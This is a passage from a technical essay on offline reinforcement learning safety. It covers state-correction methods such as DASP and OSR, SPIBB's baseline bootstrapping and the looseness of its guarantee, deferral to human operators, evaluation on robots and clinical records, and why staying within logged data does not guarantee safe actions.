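One experiment compared 50,000 states from each trained policy with the logged states in a HalfCheetah dataset. CQL and TD3+BC often visited states outside the log, and those states had very low values, while SCAS stayed almost entirely within the log. The comparison relies on a two-dimensional map that can distort distances. A more direct test added random noise to the agents' actions for a varying number of steps per episode. SCAS scored higher than TD3+BC, CQL and an earlier recovery method at every noise level and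 lost less of its original score.

The dynamics model is the weak point because it has no data on the displaced states either. A small displacement over an empty table probably changes little, but next to the bottle, it may cause the arm to hit the bottle on its way back to the intended state.

Jiang, Yao and Tan's method, OSR, trains an inverse model to output the action that leads from one state to the next, then trains the actor to imitate that model. This avoids having to predict the next state. But the training examples pair each displaced state with the action logged in the original state, and repeating the usual movement doesn't correct a gripper that is 2 centimeters too far left. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, address this weakness in imitation learning. They displace the robot's recorded position and require only the later part of its planned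 movement to match the demonstration, which leaves the earlier part free for a correction. This made three kinds of policy more robust on 51 simulated manipulation tasks.

*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) introduces DASP, the newest of these offline methods. DASP rewards actions that should lead to any state with a high density in the log, rather than to a particular state. The reward stops increasing once the density reaches a threshold. Jiang, Jiang and Tan tested DASP by pushing simulated robots with external forces of three strengths. The table gives scores before and after the largest push. RORL is an earlier method that adds a smoothing term to offline training, and OSR-10 is a variant of OSR.

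| Robot | RORL | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 66.8 → 35.4 (−47%) | 67.1 → 50.8 (−24%) | 70.4 → 54.6 (−22%) |
| Hopper | 104.8 → 82.1 (−22%) | 105.5 → 94.7 (−10%) | 108.6 → 89.5 (−18%) |
| Walker2d | 102.4 → 71.8 (−30%) | 102.0 → 88.6 (−13%) | 108.6 → 89.1 (−18%) |

The paper lists smaller losses for DASP, of 20.5, 15.8 and 14.4 percent, and describes DASP as comparable to OSR-10. Those percentages don't match DASP's scores without pushes in the same paper, which give the larger losses above. Based on the larger losses, DASP was clearly less robust than OSR-10 on two of the three robots. Both recovery methods lost less than RORL in every case, so training for recovery seems to help against pushes.

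### Falling back on the logged policy

An agent can also fall back on the behavior policy where data are scarce. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced an algorithm for this called SPIBB. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log and sets a minimum count, $N_\wedge$. Any action below the minimum keeps the probability that the behavior policy gave it. The remaining probability goes to the best action that meets the minimum.

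Suppose in some state operators went left 60 times, right 35 times and backward 5 times, and the minimum count is 10. If right has the highest estimated value, SPIBB goes right 95 percent of the time and still goes backward 5 percent of the time. A second version may take a rarely logged action less often than the operators did, but never more often. It lacks the first version's guarantee but did better in most of the tests.

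The guarantee limits how much worse than the behavior policy the new policy can be. With probability $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\text{estimated improvement},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and the estimated improvement comes from a model fitted to the log. In the paper's first test, a grid with 25 states and four actions, no return exceeds 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95. With a minimum of 10 and 95 percent confidence, the first term is about 181, so the guarantee is empty. To bring it down to 0.1, every pair would need about 33 million logs before the agent could depart from the behavior policy. *More for Less* (2023) points out that the required count also grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

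SPIBB worked much better in practice than its theorem guarantees. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs for the grid and looked at the worst 1 percent of the resulting policies. Ordinary offline learning improved on the behavior policy on average, but its worst policies performed very badly, sometimes even with large logs, because it overestimated rare actions that had a few lucky outcomes. The worst policies from SPIBB's second version still outperformed the behavior policy. In random problems with 50 states and a very good behavior policy, only the two SPIBB versions avoided serious losses. With a poor behavior policy, SPIBB was too cautious on small logs, and ordinary learning did better.

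These tests come close to isolating the constraint's effect, since SPIBB with a minimum of zero is ordinary learning. Laroche and colleagues varied the minimum in a simulated helicopter task. The task has continuous states, so they replaced exact counts with a sum of similarities to logged states where the same action was taken. With a minimum of zero, the agent did worse than the behavior policy on average. Any minimum of 1 or more improved the average, and from 8 upward the worst tenth of runs also improved on the behavior policy's worst tenth.

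*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp cutoff with a limit on the total estimated error from departing from the behavior policy. In its tests, this improved both the average and the worst results. Both methods require a known behavior policy, whereas *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates it from the log. In unfamiliar states, this estimate is only a guess at what the operators would have done, while a known controller can still act and may act well.

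### Handing the decision to a person

A person could also serve as the fallback. Research on *learning to defer* studies systems that decide for themselves or pass the case to a human expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that these systems are usually trained on a fixed set of labeled examples and judged by their errors on single predictions. It studies a language model that defers to experts with limited time, so the downside of deferring a case depends on how busy they are.

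The same limit would matter for a robot arm. If the arm makes ten decisions a second and its detector wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary actions, an operator would face a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The system could wait for several alarms in a row before calling for help, but it would then react more slowly to a real problem. The arm can at least stop and wait, which a car on a highway or a patient in intensive care can't do. Laroche and colleagues tested only a fallback to another policy, which responds at once and takes none of an operator's time, so SPIBB's results don't show how well a handover to a person would work.

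### Robots and clinical records

Trials on physical robots show that offline training can produce useful policies. These trials include the cloth-sliding task that Zhou and colleagues used for PLAS and the pick-and-place tasks that Kumar and colleagues used to test their CQL workflow in 2021. The trials measured success but did not test whether the robots stayed within the support of the training data or whether unsupported actions caused the failures.

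There were also too few trials to show that accidents are rare. After nine trials without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 accident-free trials. More recent results don't resolve this, because Park and Lee's 51 tasks are simulated, and Tarasov and Katzschmann list transfer to real robots as an open problem for ReBRAC-v2.

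The difficulty is greater for clinical logs because researchers can't test the policy on patients. Wanjari's 2026 sepsis study with Geo-IQL estimated outcomes with the agent's own critic. A common alternative, *importance sampling*, reweights logged episodes by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. It can't evaluate a treatment that no clinician gave, and Laroche and colleagues point out that the data it requires can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Geo-IQL matched the clinicians' choice in about 64 percent of steps. If matches were independent and the policy always chose the same treatment in a given state, only about 1.2 percent of ten-step episodes would match throughout, and only those would count toward the estimate.

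### Supported actions can still be harmful

A support constraint uses the log as a guide to what is safe. The arm's log may include a slip that scrapes the rack but omit a slow, careful movement that no operator had the patience to make. SPIBB would copy the slip at its logged rate if the slip were rare enough, and a detector would flag the careful movement. Chae and colleagues describe a related problem when good actions are rare. A weak constraint lets the actor drift toward overrated actions outside the log, while a strong one makes the actor imitate logged actions that are mostly poor.

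Removing known harm from the log makes an agent that stays close to the logged data more likely to be safe. Li and colleagues tested this on simulated safety tasks by deleting every transition marked as unsafe and running two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The agents did about as well as the best specialized safe method for each task. They caused few unsafe events except in tasks that involve moving in circles, where other methods struggled too. The theory behind the method requires the remaining data to cover only safe states and to contain a safe policy that can stay within them. The method also depends on the labels, since unrecorded harm stays in the log.

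Even a safe log may not show which actions are fragile. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) points out that logs typically contain undisturbed actions, so they can't show whether a policy would still work if something altered its commands. Conservative training may then reinforce fragile actions. Suppose operators always passed the bottle with a centimeter to spare, using an arm in perfect condition. A policy that copies them stays in the support at every step, but it will hit the bottle once a worn joint makes the arm drift 2 centimeters toward it. A wider path would be safer, but the log contains no example of one.
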